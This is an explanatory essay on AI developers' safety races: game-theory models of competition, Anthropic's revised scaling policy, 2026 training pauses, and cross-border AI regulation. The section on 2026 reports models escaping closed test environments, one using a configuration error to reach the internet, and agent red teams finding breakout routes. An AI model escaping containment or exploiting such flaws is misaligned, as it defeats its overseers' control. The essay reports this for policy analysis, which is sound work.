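A small disadvantage matters more in a race than in a market for steel. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models competing developers, assumes that careless ones save money and move faster. Suppose a race takes 100 steps and a careful developer completes one per period. A careless developer that moves 5 percent faster finishes in about 95 periods, and if the first to finish takes the whole prize, the careful developer gets nothing. A steel mill with costs 5 percent higher than its rival's would lose only some of its orders.

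Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always worth so much. A leader can lock in customers and get scarce chips and researchers early, but followers can copy its work and learn from its mistakes. Some scholars think followers often do better. The race may also have no end point, in which case a developer only has to stay close to the leader.

The main reason to expect an AI developer's lead to grow is that AI may speed up AI research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks, has a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A company that had such a model before its rivals could pull further ahead, whereas a steelmaker gains no comparable advantage from opening a mill a year early.

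Askell and colleagues say that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national rules might set off competition between regulators instead of making development safer. They offer no measurements. A developer's data centres are hard to move, but its customers can switch to a foreign supplier without anyone moving, much as used batteries went to existing Mexican smelters.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

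*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

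A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity toward the rival. At $e=0$ it doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ gains and loses as follows:

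- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
- If it wins, a disaster is more likely by $\varepsilon$. It wins with probability $1/n$, so the loss is $\varepsilon/n$.

Teams keep cutting until the two are equal, which gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. The table uses their formulas with $\mu = 1$, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

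| Chance of disaster when | Two teams, $e=1$ | Five teams, $e=1$ | Two teams, $e=0.5$ | Five teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. So does knowledge of capabilities, because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to take more risk. Competition weakens precautions less when skill matters more (a higher $\mu$). If $\mu$ is 3, two hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities take no risk. But if each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high enough, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

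Every team in this race would suffer from the disaster it risks, unlike a mill owner whose soot harms only the neighbours. The teams cut safety only because they dislike losing, and they would take no risk if they felt no enmity towards each other. The model also implies that a worse disaster makes the race safer, because losing would then matter less by comparison.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, by contrast, that if coming second is worth little, players in its model race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. This could happen if, for example, a rival will launch next month with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and launching first yourself carries the same risk. You face that 10 percent whether you launch or wait, so only the prize for being first affects your decision.

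That reasoning holds only if the rival will launch whatever you do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma overstates what a racer gains. If restraint by one developer makes restraint by others more likely, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Neither model can settle whether it does, because that depends on how real companies and governments respond to one another.

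### When cooperation makes sense

Askell and colleagues treat the problem as one of trust. Suppose two developers can each be careful or hasty, and a developer's payoffs are $a$ if both are careful, $b$ if it alone is careful, $c$ if it alone is hasty, and $d$ if both are hasty. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability $p$, it does better to be careful when

$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d.$$

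Suppose a developer's payoff is 10 if both it and its rival are careful, 2 if only it is careful, 8 if only it is hasty, and 4 if both are hasty. It should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. If liability for accidents cuts the payoff from being the only hasty one from 8 to 6, the threshold falls to 33 percent. If a bigger lead raises that payoff to 12, being hasty is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two states with the scrubber rule.

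Policies can therefore try to change trust or any of the four payoffs. Askell and colleagues think that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulation, liability and customers already penalize them for failures.

Industries sometimes regulate themselves successfully without a law, but voluntary schemes seem to work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for the industry, has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can impose sanctions. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such backing, and most observers consider it less successful.

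### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, which earlier versions had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version no longer implies that Anthropic would pause if it lacked those safeguards. The company said that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

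The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They describe the change as a switch in the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to raise them in some circumstances:

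- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses the lead.
- If every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will match them, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

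Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the appendix containing these promises. They fit the trust game because each commits Anthropic to being careful if others are. They also depend on Anthropic knowing what its rivals are doing, and the company admits that it often won't.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept its existing protections. The policy change resembles the pattern that Konisky's survey of American environmental managers suggested, in which competition discourages stricter standards more than it loosens existing ones. Anthropic was also responding to what rivals might do, since the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", according to the policy. The change is therefore evidence that fear of competition can weaken a commitment, but much weaker evidence that careful developers actually lose out.

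In climate policy terms, Anthropic argues that leakage could exceed 100 percent, so a unilateral pause would leave the world less safe. The low leakage measured under Europe's carbon market is a reason to be sceptical, though carbon prices were low in those years. The evidence may also not carry over to AI, because climate damage depends on total emissions, while the danger from AI may depend mainly on which developer is ahead.

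Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped a closed test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

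OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review, and said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for those.

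These pauses can't show whether a careful developer loses customers. They stopped work on future models, while customers kept using models OpenAI had already released. If a company releases a major model every six months, an 11-day delay is 6 percent of the cycle, and a later launch could easily hide its effect. Any customers who left might have left because of the break-ins rather than the pause. Anthropic also paused some of its training over the summer, so OpenAI's customers had less reason to switch to it. A study like Greenstone's would need many similar developers, some of which paused for reasons unrelated to their own accidents, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

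The pauses also followed failures that threatened OpenAI itself. A company gains more from stopping to fix a leak in its own system than from spending money to protect strangers, so even if the pauses cost OpenAI nothing, they would be weak evidence about safety measures that the market doesn't reward.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026) lists the essay's three steps as outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. One developer moved toward caution and a rival promised to follow, as in a race to the top. But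 a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, and neither company promised to slow down alone.

### Rules for AI that crosses borders

Like manufacturers, AI companies have threatened to leave jurisdictions over regulation. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. The governor vetoed the bill that September, giving other reasons, and a year later signed a narrower law, SB 53.

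Both measures worked partly like product rules, so a developer could escape them only by giving up its customers in Europe or California. Developers' threats to leave are therefore less credible, and strict rules could spread.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast that parts of the AI Act would spread beyond the EU. They expected some companies to sell the same compliant product everywhere, because a separate version can require a fundamental change early in development and leave the company maintaining two sets of software. This corresponds to a high $F$ in the carmaker example.

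"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" (2022) predicts that some companies will follow the EU's AI rules even in products they sell elsewhere. It considers this most likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal software and some biometric systems, and less likely for credit scoring and government uses, because those markets tend to be regional. The "high-risk" products that faced the main duties made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. The report also predicts that other governments will copy parts of the law, with China more likely to do so than the United States.

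The forecast's main test is still to come, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission argued that the necessary technical standards weren't ready, but it also wanted simpler rules to help European firms compete, so the delay is at best a mixed example of competition weakening a rule.

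Some standards have spread from companies to governments. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023. They say these frameworks helped shape SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Weaker standards could spread the same way, and they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

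Product rules do less about accidents during training. OpenAI's September incident involved a research model that no customer had bought, and a finished product may reveal little about how its developer contained it during training. These accidents are like the pollution from steelmaking, in that the harm comes from the production process.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a remedy that resembles a border charge but would ban goods instead of taxing them. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose AI regulation met international standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries inputs such as specialised chips. The proposal excludes military AI. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an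 International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few large countries could start the scheme, and the loss of trade would push others to join.

The ban would lead other industries to support AI regulation. Suppose lax rules earn a country's AI developers an extra $2 billion a year, and its carmakers, who use the developers' systems, sell $50 billion of cars to certified countries. The carmakers would then have a strong reason to lobby for stricter AI rules.

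The waste and carbon cases suggest where such a scheme could fail. Customs officers can't tell which AI helped design a car by inspecting the car. Certifying countries instead of companies avoids that problem, but a careful developer in an uncertified country gets no credit for its care, like a clean mill charged a default carbon rate. Certificates are also unreliable if inspections are weak. Trager and colleagues take the International Maritime Organization as one of their models, and its Hong Kong Convention covered the Bangladeshi yard where nine workers died in August 2026.

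### Whether customers choose less restrained systems

A developer can also become less competitive when safety measures limit what its system does. Askell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a built-in speed limit. Whether customers accept such a limit probably depends on whom it protects. A business may gladly pay for an AI agent that asks before it pays an invoice, because the business would bear the cost of a mistake, but it has less reason to want an agent that refuses to probe a stranger's network, because the stranger would bear the harm.

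On this reasoning, customers should move to less restrained AI systems mainly where the harm falls on outsiders, as companies with toxic sludge move to contractors who don't ask what happens to it. Competition between customers could add to this shift. If one software company ships faster by letting its agents work without approval, its rivals may feel they have to do the same.

It is unclear how many customers would switch developers because of tighter restrictions. When a developer tightens restrictions on one product but not on a similar one, researchers could compare how many customers leave each. They would have to separate customers who left because of the restrictions from those who left for a better model, which is hard when new models appear every few months.
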